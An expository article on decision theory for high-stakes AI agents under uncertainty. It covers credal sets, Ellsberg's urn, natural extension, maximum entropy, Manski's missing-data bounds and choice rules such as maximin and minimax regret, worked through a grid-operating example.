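# Acting on minimal knowledge and guarding against the worst case: decision theory for high-stakes AI agents

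## Choosing when the probabilities are missing

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choice will lead to. In the standard version, the agent assigns a probability to each way things might turn out and picks the option whose results have the best probability-weighted average. A smaller branch deals with agents that lack these probabilities. Economists and statisticians built most of it well before anyone worried about artificial agents, but it does not require the agent to be human. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) applies the same formal structure to any decision maker, person or machine.

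### Acts, states and expected value

The agent has a list of *acts*, the options open to it, and a list of *states*, the ways the world could be that affect the result but are outside its control. Each act and state together produce an *outcome*, and the outcome's *utility* is a number for how good it is by the agent's own standards.

Suppose an agent controls a regional electricity grid and must decide tonight how to run it tomorrow, when the weather will be either calm or stormy. It can run the grid without reserve, relying on the plants and lines already in service. It can buy reserve by paying generators to stand by. Or it can shed load in advance, deliberately cutting off some customers to reduce strain on the network. The utility values below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

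| Act | Calm | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Run without reserve | 120 | −100 |
| Buy reserve | 60 | 20 |
| Shed load in advance | 30 | 30 |

Nearly all decision theorists agree that the first step is to rule out any *dominated* act, meaning one for which some other act does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. No act is dominated here, so the table alone does not determine the choice. Running without reserve is best in calm weather, and shedding load is best in a storm. Buying reserve beats running without reserve in a storm and beats shedding load in calm weather.

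An agent that knows the probability of each state can compare acts by their *expected value*, which is the sum of an act's payoffs, each multiplied by the probability of the state that produces it. If *p* is the probability of a storm, running without reserve has an expected value of 120(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 120 − 220*p*. Buying reserve has an expected value of 60 − 40*p*, and shedding load is worth 30 regardless of *p*. Running without reserve is therefore best when *p* is below 1/3, buying reserve is best between 1/3 and 3/4, and shedding load is best above 3/4. For example, the three acts are worth 76, 52 and 30 at *p* = 0.2, and 43, 46 and 30 at *p* = 0.35.

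Now suppose the agent's evidence shows only that the probability of a storm is between 0.1 and 0.4. Running without reserve has the higher expected value at 0.1 (98 against 56), but buying reserve has the higher expected value at 0.4 (44 against 32). Shedding load is worse than buying reserve across the whole range, but the agent still can't tell whether buying reserve is better than running without it.

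The agent could spread weights over all the values of *p* from 0.1 to 0.4 and average them. Because expected value is linear in *p*, only the average would affect the choice. An average of 0.25, the midpoint, means running without reserve, while an average of 0.35 means buying it. The choice therefore depends on the weights, and the agent has no evidence about them. Symmetry does not help much either, because treating calm and storm as equally likely gives 0.5, which the agent already knows to be wrong.

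This indecision is different from indifference. An agent that knew *p* to be exactly 1/3 would be indifferent, and one extra unit of payoff for either option would settle its choice. But if both payoffs of buying reserve rose by one unit, the crossing point would move only from 0.333 to 0.328, which is still well inside the range, so an agent that knows only the range still couldn't choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses this insensitivity to small improvements to distinguish the two.

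### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight drew a distinction that applies to the grid agent's situation. He used "risk" for cases in which people know how often each outcome occurs in a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past records. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which they do not know this, usually because the situation is too unlike any other to belong to such a group.

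*Knightian uncertainty* now means, roughly, that the agent has no grounds to pick a single probability distribution, a full assignment of probabilities to the states. Dominitz and Manski treat "ambiguity" and "deep uncertainty" as synonyms. Knightian uncertainty comes in degrees, the most extreme being *complete ignorance*, where the agent has no information about which states are more likely than others. The grid agent can rule out a storm probability of 0.9, so it is somewhere between risk and complete ignorance. The usual way to describe such a position is with a *credal set*, a set of distributions that all fit what the agent knows.

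### Savage's theorem

The statistician Leonard Savage made a well-known argument in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that none of this should matter to a rational agent. Gaifman and Liu's *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* describes his framework as starting from states, consequences, acts that assign a consequence to each state, and the agent's preferences among those acts. Savage derived probabilities instead of assuming them at the start.

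He did so by placing conditions on the preferences. The agent must be able to rank any two acts, and its rankings must not be circular. It must reject dominated acts. If it would rather stake a prize on a storm than on calm weather, it must keep that preference when the prize grows or shrinks. Finally, if two acts give the same result in some state, that shared result must not affect which one it prefers. Savage called this last condition the *sure-thing principle*. The shared result matters only if that state occurs, and in that state the choice between the two acts makes no difference.

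Savage proved that an agent whose preferences meet these conditions, and a few more technical ones, always chooses as if it assigned a probability to every state and a utility to every outcome and preferred the act with the higher expected utility. (The payoffs in the grid table are already utilities, so their expected value is their expected utility.) On this view, an observer could measure the uncertainty that Knight called unmeasurable by offering the agent bets. If the agent is indifferent between winning a prize if there is a storm and winning the same prize if it draws a red ball from an urn with 30 red balls in 100, then its probability of a storm is 0.3.

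The theorem does not settle whether the grid agent should buy reserve. If the agent obeys the axioms and runs without reserve, it behaves as if *p* were at most 1/3. A second agent with the same evidence and utilities can also obey the axioms, buy reserve, and behave as if *p* were at least 1/3. Both satisfy Savage's conditions, which constrain how an agent's choices fit together but not how well its probabilities match the weather. The probabilities and utilities that the theorem derives from an agent's preferences also need not be its actual beliefs and desires, a point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* credits to Zynda and to Meacham and Weisberg.

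### Ellsberg's urn

Whether a reasonable agent must obey the axioms at all is a separate question. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* describes a case in which many people violate them and don't want to obey them. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and there are four bets on its color, with prizes in dollars.

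| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On red | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| On black | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| On red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| On black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Ellsberg asked people to choose between a bet on red and a bet on black, and then between a bet on red or yellow and a bet on black or yellow. Very often they chose red the first time and black or yellow the second.

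No single set of probabilities is consistent with both choices. If the three colours have probabilities *r*, *b* and *y*, someone who maximises expected utility and prefers a bet on red to a bet on black must have *r* > *b*. Preferring a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow requires *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, so *b* > *r*, which contradicts the first inequality. The contradiction remains whatever the size of the prize, so long as winning is better than losing.

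The choices also directly violate Savage's sure-thing principle. If the ball is yellow, both bets in the first pair pay nothing and both bets in the second pay 100 dollars. The principle therefore requires ignoring yellow when comparing the bets within each pair, and the two pairs then present the same choice.

The chances of winning explain why people switch. The bet on red wins with probability 1/3, while the bet on black wins with a probability anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Adding the same yellow prize to both bets removes the uncertainty from the bet on black and introduces it into the bet on red. The chance of drawing black or yellow is exactly 2/3, while the chance of drawing red or yellow could be anything from 1/3 to 1. People who choose in the common way take the bet with the known chance both times.

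Rules designed for complete ignorance do not explain the pattern either. If acts are compared only by their best and worst payoffs, all four tie, because the best payoff in every row is 100 and the worst is 0. Ellsberg concluded that people were responding not only to payoffs and likelihoods but also to how much they trusted their information about the likelihoods, a quality he called ambiguity.

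Ellsberg's evidence for this pattern was informal. He asked colleagues to make hypothetical choices and gave them time to reconsider. Some, including Paul Samuelson, stuck to the axioms. Others kept their choices even after seeing that those choices violated the axioms, and Ellsberg counted Savage himself among them. Later experiments found the pattern in many subjects, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites work by Binmore and colleagues and by Voorhoeve and colleagues that found it less often than its fame would suggest. Al-Najjar and Weinstein offer a rival explanation, that people may suspect whoever offers them a bet of rigging the odds. Ordinary probabilities can represent that suspicion.

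That explanation would not apply to the grid agent, since nobody can rig a storm. But how often human subjects show the pattern matters less here than that it is orderly and that careful people defend it on reflection, which makes it hard to dismiss as a slip. This does not prove that an agent ought to choose this way, and a defender of Savage can still hold that these people are making a mistake.

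### What high stakes add

Vague probabilities are a serious problem when more data may not sharpen them, the payoffs are large, and a bad choice can't be corrected quickly. High-stakes work often meets all three conditions.

A sample may be too small to narrow the possibilities much. If two draws from the uncertain part of Ellsberg's urn give one black ball and one yellow, they rule out only two of the 61 possible mixtures, all black and all yellow. Ellsberg reported that small samples like this did little to change people's choices. Records may also be incomplete, and collecting more with the same gaps doesn't help. Suppose the grid agent has a log of 1,000 past days with forecasts like tonight's, showing 100 storms and 600 calm days, with the other 300 days left blank. Storms came on 100 of the 1,000 days if every blank day was calm, and on 400 if every blank day was stormy, which gives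 the range from 0.1 to 0.4 for the chance of a storm. A log of 100,000 days with the same share of blanks would give the same range.

Dominitz and Manski give general limits for the average of a quantity that lies between 0 and 1 when some cases are missing. The lower limit is the average among the recorded cases times the share recorded, and the upper limit is that figure plus the share missing. The gap between the limits is therefore the share missing, whatever the sample size. People usually assume that the missing cases resemble the recorded ones. Under that assumption, the storm probability is one in seven and the agent buys no reserve. But storms knock out weather stations, so the blank days may have been stormier than the rest. If more than 233 of the 300 blank days were stormy, the agent should have bought reserve, and nothing in the log rules that out. The decision then depends on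 the assumption, and Dominitz and Manski call confidence based on such assumptions "incredible certitude". The limits apply to any reasoner, human or machine. Dominitz and Manski also see no sign that machine-learning systems of the current kind will handle missing data better than people do, though this is a judgement about where the technology is heading.

When losses are extreme, small errors in a probability cause large errors in expected value. Suppose the payoff of running without reserve in a storm is −*L* instead of −100. Buying reserve then becomes the better act once the probability of a storm exceeds 60/(80 + *L*). With *L* = 100, this threshold is 1/3, as before. With *L* = 10,000, a figure more like a regional blackout, it is about 0.006, or one day in 168, so the agent has to distinguish a probability of 0.005 from one of 0.007. If days are independent, reducing the standard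 error of the estimate to 0.001 would take roughly 6,000 comparable days, or more than sixteen years. An error of 0.001 would still change the expected value of running without reserve by about 10 units. The formula remains correct, but the agent is unlikely to know the probability precisely enough to apply it reliably.

Part of the appeal of expected value is that good and bad results tend to even out over many decisions, but an irreversible error can prevent this. Knight found it hard to imagine an intelligent person treating any single case as wholly isolated from the rest, except when a decision puts a whole fortune or a life at stake. Suppose that the first storm to hit the grid without reserve wrecks it for good, and that the probability of a storm is 0.1 each day. Based on the table, running without reserve has an expected value of 98 a day, against 56 for buying reserve. Yet without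 reserve, the grid's chance of surviving ten days is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%.

A follower of Savage could fairly reply that the −100 in the table is wrong because it leaves out the value of all the days that the wreck destroys, and that with the right number expected utility would recommend buying reserve. But this correction treats an irreversible error as an extreme loss, so the agent still needs a precise probability and must also put a figure on everything it stands to lose. It cannot learn the probability by trial and error, because it could not continue after the first bad trial.

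When data are thin or incomplete, an agent needs sets of probabilities and rules for choosing with them. When losses could be extreme, it needs to measure the worst cases separately from the average. When errors would be irreversible, it needs to plan cautiously, ask for help and keep its risk under a stated limit.

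## Describing what the agent knows with a set of probabilities

The grid agent's log records the chance of a storm as between 0.1 and 0.4, with no reason to favour any value in that range. The agent can keep the whole range by using a credal set that is closed and convex. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, so it covers the probabilities 0.1 and 0.4. "Convex" means that every weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in the set.

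An act then has a range of expected values. Its *lower expectation* is the smallest expected value over the set, and its *upper expectation* is the largest. Running without reserve has a lower expectation of 32 and an upper expectation of 98. The expected value of buying reserve ranges from 44 to 56, and that of shedding load is 30 for every probability in the set. Expected value is linear in the probabilities, so the extremes occur at the corners of the set, and the agent only has to check 0.1 and 0.4.

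The lower probability of an event is the lower expectation of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. For the grid agent it is 0.1 for a storm and 0.6 for calm weather, which add up to 0.7, or 0.3 short of 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Franz Huber's proposal to use this kind of shortfall to measure how far the evidence leaves a question open. Here the shortfall matches the share of blank days in the log. With a single distribution it is always zero, however little evidence there is.

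A credal set contains more information than a list of probability ranges. In Ellsberg's urn, the chance of black is anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and so is the chance of yellow. Every distribution in the set makes these two chances add up to exactly 2/3, so the popular bet on black or yellow has a known chance of winning. Adding the two ranges would only show that the sum is between 0 and 4/3.

A convex set can't always represent a judgement that two things are independent, though. Suppose one distribution gives each of two events a probability of 1/3, another gives each of them 2/3, and the events are independent under both. Under an equal average of the two distributions, each event has probability 1/2, but both happen together with probability 5/18 instead of the 1/4 that independence would require. Averaging has created a correlation that neither distribution contained. Adding such averages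 to the set never changes a lower expectation.

### From a few judgements to bounds on everything else

An agent usually starts with a few separate judgements and has to work out the set of probabilities consistent with them. Suppose the grid depends on two transmission lines. Engineers tell the agent that line A will fail tomorrow with probability at most 0.1 and line B with probability at most 0.2, but they don't know whether the failures tend to coincide. If one line fails, the loss is 10 units, and if both fail, it is 1,000. The agent needs to work out how large the expected loss could be.

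Let *a* be the probability that only A fails, *b* the probability that only B fails, and *c* the probability that both fail. The engineers' judgements are *a* + *c* ≤ 0.1 and *b* + *c* ≤ 0.2, and the expected loss is 10*a* + 10*b* + 1,000*c*. Maximising a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums is a *linear programme*, which standard software solves quickly. The largest expected loss here is 101, when *a* = 0, *b* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.1, so that A never fails without B.

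No compatible distribution does worse, because the loss is never more than the sum of 990 if A fails and 10 if B fails. This sum is 990 if only A fails, 10 if only B fails, and 1,000 if both fail. Its expected value is at most 990 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.2 = 101, so the expected loss can't exceed 101 either.

The statistician Peter Walley called this kind of calculation *natural extension* in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). Suppose the agent judges that some quantities *g*₁, …, *g*ₙ have expected values of at least *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ. The natural extension to any other quantity *f* is the tightest lower bound on the expected value of *f* that follows from these judgements. It equals the smallest value of the sum of *p*(*s*)*f*(*s*) over all states *s*, where *p* ranges over the probability distributions that satisfy every judgement. Upper limits fit the same form, because saying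 that *g* has an expected value of at most *c* is the same as saying that −*g* has an expected value of at least −*c*.

If the agent had assumed that the lines fail independently and used the highest failure rates the engineers allow, it would have calculated a 0.02 probability that both fail and an expected loss of 22.6. That is less than a quarter of the worst-case figure. Nothing the engineers said supports assuming independence, and a storm that brings down one line may well bring down the other.

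### When judgements clash

Some judgements contradict each other. Suppose an agent gives a storm a lower probability of 0.5 and calm weather a lower probability of 0.6. No distribution satisfies both, so the linear programme has no solution.

Walley explained the fault in terms of bets. He interpreted a lower expectation as the highest price the agent would pay for an uncertain reward, and an upper expectation as the lowest price at which it would sell one. This agent would pay 0.5 for a ticket that pays 1 if there is a storm, and 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 if it is calm. If it bought both, it would spend 1.1 and receive exactly 1, losing 0.1 whatever the weather. A set of judgements *avoids sure loss* if no combination of the bets it commits the agent to accepting guarantees a loss. When the number of states is finite, a set of judgements avoids sure loss exactly when at least one probability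 distribution satisfies them all.

*Coherence* is a stricter condition that requires each stated bound to be as tight as the others imply. Suppose the engineers add that both lines will fail with probability at most 0.15. Nobody could exploit their judgements for a certain profit, but the limit on line A already implies that both fail with probability at most 0.1. Natural extension tightens the bound from 0.15 to 0.1. Bounds are coherent exactly when they are the lower expectations of some credal set.

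Bets also show what the width of a range means in practice. With a range from 0.1 to 0.4, the agent would buy a storm ticket for 0.1 or less, sell one for 0.4 or more, and could decline to trade at prices in between. An agent with a single probability always finds at least one side of a bet acceptable, because the two sides have opposite expected values. The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that refusing bets reveals little about belief, since an agent might refuse everything except absurdly good odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants this objection some merit, but weighs it against Mark Kaplan's reply that when someone is forced to name a number, their answer is no evidence that they had a reason to choose it.

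### A die that averages 4.5

In the 1960s, the physicist Edwin Jaynes asked for the probability of rolling a six with a die whose average score is 4.5, compared with 3.5 for a fair die. The problem shows how far a credal set can differ from a single best guess.

Natural extension puts the probability of a six between 0 and 0.7. The upper limit comes from a die that shows six with probability 0.7 and one with probability 0.3. No die can exceed it, because a ticket that pays 1 on a six and 0 otherwise never pays more than (score − 1)/5, which has an expected value of (4.5 − 1)/5, or 0.7. The lower limit comes from a die that shows only fours and fives, equally often. By the same method, the average also limits the probability of a five or a six to between 0.25 and 0.875.

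Jaynes chose the distribution in the set with the greatest *entropy*. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and equals minus the sum of each probability times its logarithm. For a die with an average roll of 4.5, the maximum-entropy distribution makes each number about 1.45 times as likely as the next lower one and gives six a probability of about 0.347.

The average is equally compatible with 0.2 or 0.6, so choosing 0.347 needs some justification beyond the average, even though supporters of the method often say that this distribution assumes the least.

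### What maximum entropy guarantees

One justification treats the problem as a game. A forecaster announces a probability for each face, someone rolls the die, and the forecaster loses minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the face that came up. This *logarithmic loss* is small if the forecaster gave the result a high probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The forecaster knows only that the true distribution belongs to the credal set. Announcing the maximum-entropy distribution minimizes its worst-case expected loss. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, trace this result back at least to Flemming Topsøe in 1979.

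For the die, the forecaster makes each face a fixed multiple as likely as the next lower face, so the logarithm of a face's probability increases linearly with its score. The forecaster's loss is therefore about 3.28 − 0.371 × score, using natural logarithms, and its expected value depends only on the average score. Every distribution in the set has the same average score, so the expected loss is 1.61 for all of them.

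The second step shows that no other announcement has a better worst case. Under logarithmic loss, a forecaster does best on average by announcing the true distribution. If the die followed the maximum-entropy distribution, any other announcement would have an expected loss above 1.61, so its worst case must also be above 1.61. Announcing equal chances for all six faces, for example, has a loss of 1.79 on every roll. Announcing 0.7 for six and 0.3 for one risks an infinite loss, because a four might come up.

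Grünwald and Dawid show that for logarithmic loss, under very general conditions, the maximum-entropy distribution in a closed and convex set is also the *least favourable distribution*, the one whose best announcement has the highest expected loss.

They also show why the result changes for other losses. Ordinary entropy is the lowest expected logarithmic loss that any announcement can achieve. A different loss has a different lowest expected value, and so a different "entropy" to maximise. The Brier score, for example, adds up the squared differences between the announced probabilities and the result, counting the face that came up as 1 and the others as 0. Its entropy is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. If the agent instead names one face and loses 1 when it is wrong, the entropy is 1 minus the largest probability. Each loss gives a different least favourable distribution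 for Jaynes's die.

| Loss | One | Two | Three | Four | Five | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |
| Brier score | 0.024 | 0.081 | 0.138 | 0.195 | 0.252 | 0.310 |
| Naming one face | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Using the wrong row can increase the expected loss. Under the Brier score, announcing the second row gives an expected loss of 0.776 for every die in the set. Announcing Jaynes's distribution instead gives an expected loss of 0.823 if the die shows only fours and fives.

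When the agent must name one face, the least favourable distribution doesn't settle which to name, because four faces tie for most likely in the table's last row. An agent that always names six would never be right if the die showed only fours and fives. One that chooses evenly among the four could be right as little as 15.6% of the time, if the die showed only twos and sixes. But an agent that names three, four, five and six with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 is right at least 25% of the time for every die in the set. Grünwald and Dawid warn that with losses like this one, maximising entropy and then taking any best response may not give the safest act.

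The figure 0.347 is therefore a good forecast to announce when logarithmic loss is what matters, as in data compression, but the agent cannot safely reuse it as a probability elsewhere. For example, an agent that paid 0.347 for a ticket on six would lose the whole price if the die never showed a six. Grünwald and Dawid take no side on whether anyone ought to maximise entropy or plan for the worst case.

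### Bounds when data are missing

The limits for the die come from an average that the agent knows exactly, while those for the grid agent come from gaps in a log. The econometrician Charles Manski developed this second way of finding limits from 1989 onwards. Suppose a company knows the results of 80% of the jobs an automated system has handled, and 90% of those succeeded. Recorded successes then make up 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of all jobs. The overall success rate is 0.72 if every unrecorded job failed and 0.92 if every one succeeded.

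If the company assumes that the unrecorded jobs went like the recorded ones, it gets 0.90, which is near the top of the range. If it has grounds to believe only that unrecorded jobs succeed between 0 and 30 percentage points less often than recorded ones, the range narrows to between 0.84 and 0.90. Dominitz and Manski recommend trying assumptions of different strengths to see what each one adds, because stronger assumptions give narrower ranges but are harder to believe.

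Without such assumptions, the range can be nearly useless. Dominitz and Manski cite a May 2024 poll in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded. From the data alone, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

An agent's own choices create gaps too, because it never sees what would have happened if it had acted differently. Suppose the grid agent bought reserve on half of a series of days and ran without it on the other half, and scored each day from 0 to 1. It lacks half the scores for each policy, so each policy's average over all the days has a range 0.5 wide. The difference between the two averages then has a range 1 wide, which always includes zero, so the agent can't tell from the log alone which policy is better. It could reasonably assume that the two groups of days were alike if it had chosen between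 the policies at random, but not if it had bought reserve whenever the sky looked bad.

Dominitz and Manski (2025) apply this reasoning to claims about superintelligent prediction. They see intelligence as partly the ability to decide which possibilities to take seriously, without ruling any out on weak grounds or ignoring good evidence. A superintelligent predictor would have to do this better than people when data are missing. But in the published machine-learning research they reviewed, developers mostly delete incomplete cases or fill the gaps with artificial values. The developers assume that missing cases resemble recorded ones once the system has accounted for enough other variables. Dominitz and Manski see no general reason why more variables should make this assumption true, and they found no work that used weaker assumptions to produce a range.

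No amount of computing power would narrow the range of 0.72 to 0.92 without new records or further assumptions. The forecast about AI is less certain, because it depends on what developers have published so far. A machine can calculate bounds as easily as a person and might be better at tracking down the missing cases, which Dominitz and Manski count as a real remedy. They also allow that a different kind of AI might one day find an approach no human has imagined.

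### Belief functions and Choquet integrals

A *belief function* is another way to represent partial knowledge, useful when data has gaps. It distributes weight over groups of states as well as single states. Using its log, the grid agent assigns 0.1 to "storm", 0.6 to "calm" and 0.3 to "storm or calm", which covers the blank days. An event's lower probability is the total weight on the states and groups that lie entirely inside it.

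The *Choquet integral* turns such lower probabilities into a value for an act. It starts from the act's worst payoff and adds each improvement, multiplied by the lower probability of doing at least that well. Buying reserve pays at least 20 and pays 40 more in calm weather, so its value is 20 + 40 × 0.6, or 44, which equals its lower expectation. In effect, the calculation assigns each uncommitted weight to the worst state in its group.

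The match is exact for belief functions and for a somewhat broader class of lower probabilities, but lower probabilities can leave out part of what the agent knows. Suppose an agent worked out the tightest bounds on every event's probability for Jaynes's die and kept only those bounds. The Choquet integral of the score would be 3.075, although every distribution in the original set averages 4.5. A die that averages 3.075 would also satisfy the bounds. An agent that knows something about averages should therefore keep the credal set itself, or the constraints that define it.

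### Missing probability in a universal agent

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) applies these tools to AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers an enormous class of computer programs that might be generating its observations, gives simpler programs more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run it exactly, but theorists use it to study what a very general agent would do.

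Some of AIXI's programs stop producing output partway through, and no algorithm can identify and remove them all. As a result, the probabilities of the possible next observations may add up to less than 1. For example, if there are two possible observations, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the agent has to decide how to interpret the missing 0.2.

Theorists usually treat the missing probability as the probability that the agent dies, after which the agent receives no more reward. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of death. They argue that treating it as total ignorance about what comes next, like the blank days in the grid log, is just as natural. The first observation then has a probability between 0.5 and 0.7, and the agent's beliefs form a credal set. The Choquet integral gives the lowest expected reward over that set.

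The two readings often agree. If rewards are never negative and zero is a possible reward, the worst continuation is zero reward forever, which is worth the same as death. But in one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. A safe action always gives 1, while a risky action gives 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the interaction first. Rewards count for half in the first step, a quarter in the second, and so on. If the missing probability means death, always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, even the worst continuation gives 1 at every step, so always taking the risky action is worth 4/3 and is the better choice.

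A worst-case calculation can therefore make an agent bolder, because it covers only the outcomes in the agent's model, and this model includes none as bad as being destroyed.

Treating the missing probability as ignorance has a technical advantage too. Under fairly mild conditions, a program can approximate a policy's value with estimates that only rise towards it. This is not generally possible when treating it as the chance of death if rewards can be negative. But Wyeth and Hutter say ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. They suggest theorists might instead look for a principled way to rescale the probabilities so they add up to 1.

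### Are the edges arbitrary?

The main objection to credal sets is that they replace one doubtful number with two. If the agent can't justify saying that the chance of a storm is exactly 0.25, the objection goes, it can't justify treating 0.4 as possible and 0.401 as impossible either. Replacing the set with a set of sets raises the same problem again. Williamson concludes that the agent should stop at a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a model of belief should be only as complicated as its task requires, and that a single number cannot represent states such as suspended judgement.

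The objection is weak when the limits come from data. The limits of 0.72 and 0.92 follow from the share of jobs with missing results and the success rate among the rest, so the company didn't choose them. A small sample would still make both limits uncertain.

It has much more force when the edges come from opinion, like the engineers' limit of 0.1 for line A, which they could probably have set at 0.11. But the agent can calculate how much that difference matters, because the proof of the worst-case loss gave line A a weight of 990 and line B a weight of 10. Raising the limit for A by 0.01 therefore adds 9.9 to the worst-case loss, while raising the limit for B by the same amount adds only 0.1. The agent can ask the engineers to examine line A more closely without asking them to do the same for line B.

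An agent that doubts the bounds of its set of probabilities can also widen them. If the true distribution was in the original set, it is still in the wider one, so the bounds remain correct. No adjustment to a single probability is safe in this way. But wider bounds are less informative, and an agent that keeps widening them will end up ignoring good evidence. How wide the bounds can usefully be depends on the decision and on the rule the agent uses to choose an action when it has a set of probabilities.

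A harder problem is checking a range of probabilities against experience. An agent that announces a single probability of a storm each night can measure its logarithmic loss and adjust, because on average it does best by announcing the true chance. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no single-number score can do the same for ranges, which would require giving an agent its best expected result only when it reports the range it actually holds. Researchers have since proposed scores that meet weaker conditions, but the agent still lacks a standard way to learn from its record whether its range was too wide.

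## Rules for choosing under a set of probabilities

The grid agent knows that the chance of a storm is between 0.1 and 0.4, and it must decide how to run the grid tomorrow. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing with such a range, and these rules can recommend different acts even when there are only three acts and two states. Most of them adapt older rules that use no probabilities.

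### Rules without probabilities

Let *u*(*a*, *s*) be the payoff of act *a* in state *s*. Under *maximin*, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in the 1940s, the agent picks the act whose smallest payoff, minₛ *u*(*a*, *s*), is largest. The smallest payoffs are −100 for running without reserve, 20 for buying reserve and 30 for shedding load, so the agent sheds load. It would still shed load if the payoff of running without reserve in calm weather were a million.

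Under *minimax regret*, the agent picks the act whose largest regret is smallest. The regret of an act *a* in a state *s* is the best payoff available in that state minus the act's own payoff, or max_b *u*(*b*, *s*) − *u*(*a*, *s*).

| Act | Regret if calm | Regret if stormy | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run without reserve | 0 | 130 | 130 |
| Buy reserve | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| Shed load in advance | 90 | 0 | 90 |

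Here the agent buys reserve. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, points out that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, but the two rules agree only in special cases. Maximin compares actions by how bad their outcomes could be, while regret measures how much the agent loses by not knowing the state. Shedding load has high regret because it gives up 90 units if the weather is calm.

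The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each act by a weighted average of its worst and best payoffs. The agent chooses a degree of pessimism α between 0 and 1, and an act's score is α times its worst payoff plus (1 − α) times its best. No act in the table has a higher payoff in a storm than in calm weather, so each score is the act's expected value with α in place of the storm probability. The agent runs without reserve if α is below 1/3, buys reserve if it is between 1/3 and 3/4, and sheds load if it is above 3/4. But α describes the agent's temperament, so it can't be checked against weather records.

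Laplace's rule gives every state the same probability. The three acts then have expected values of 10, 40 and 30, so the agent buys reserve. But the choice depends on how the agent lists the states. If it splits "calm" into clear, cloudy and foggy, the probability of a storm falls to 0.25 and the agent runs without reserve. If it keeps "calm" whole and lists four kinds of storm, the probability of a storm rises to 0.8 and the agent sheds load.

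### Using the range

Unlike maximin, the *worst-case expected value rule* uses the agent's evidence that a storm is fairly unlikely. The agent picks the act *a* with the largest lower expectation, min over *p* in *C* of *E*ₚ(*a*), where *E*ₚ(*a*) is the expected value of *a* under distribution *p* and *C* is the credal set. The rule is usually called Γ-maximin, or Gamma-maximin. It gives the same answer as maximin if *C* contains every possible distribution, and it reduces to ordinary expected value if *C* contains only one.

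| Act | Expected value at 0.1 | Expected value at 0.4 | Largest expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run without reserve | 98 | 32 | 12 |
| Buy reserve | 56 | 44 | 42 |
| Shed load in advance | 30 | 30 | 68 |

The lower expectations are 32, 44 and 30, so the agent buys reserve. An optimist could instead choose the option with the largest upper expectation, a rule known as Γ-maximax, and would run without reserve, which has an upper expectation of 98.

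Regret extends to credal sets similarly. An act's expected shortfall under *p* is max_b *E*ₚ(*b*) − *E*ₚ(*a*), and the agent picks the act whose largest shortfall over *C* is smallest. Here too it only has to check the two ends of the range, because the best available expected value is convex in the storm probability, so each act's shortfall is largest at one end. Running without reserve falls short by at most 12, when the storm probability is 0.4, and buying reserve by at most 42, when it is 0.1. The agent therefore runs without reserve, whereas under minimax regret without probabilities it would buy reserve.

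The choice changed because the evidence rules out the high storm probabilities at which going without reserve is a serious mistake. If the upper end of the range were above about 0.57, the agent would buy reserve again. The worst-case expected value rule calls for reserve as soon as the upper end passes 1/3, no matter how little reserve helps at the upper end or how much it wastes at 0.1.

These shortfalls compare the agent with one that knows the storm probability. If we instead compare it with one that knows tomorrow's weather, each option's shortfall is the largest expected value of its regrets in the earlier table, and the figures become 52, 55 and 81. Running without reserve is still best, but only by 3. An agent that uses regret should therefore say which better-informed agent it is comparing itself with.

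### Splitting the difference

Manski's main illustration is a planner choosing between two treatments for a population. The same reasoning applies to the company whose automated system has a success rate between 0.72 and 0.92. Suppose the company also has a newer system and knows the results of only 65% of its jobs, all of which succeeded. The newer system's success rate is therefore between 0.65 and 1.

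If every job must go to the same system, maximin selects the old one, since its worst case of 0.72 is better than the new one's 0.65. Minimax regret selects the new one, since its largest possible regret is 0.92 − 0.65 = 0.27, compared with 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 for the old one.

If the company can divide the jobs, maximin still sends all of them to the old system, but minimax regret splits them. Manski's formula sets the new system's share at the old system's largest regret divided by the sum of both systems' largest regrets, which is 0.28/(0.28 + 0.27), or about 51%. The largest possible regret falls to about 0.14, about half of what it would be with either system alone. Some jobs are certain to go to the worse system, but not all of them.

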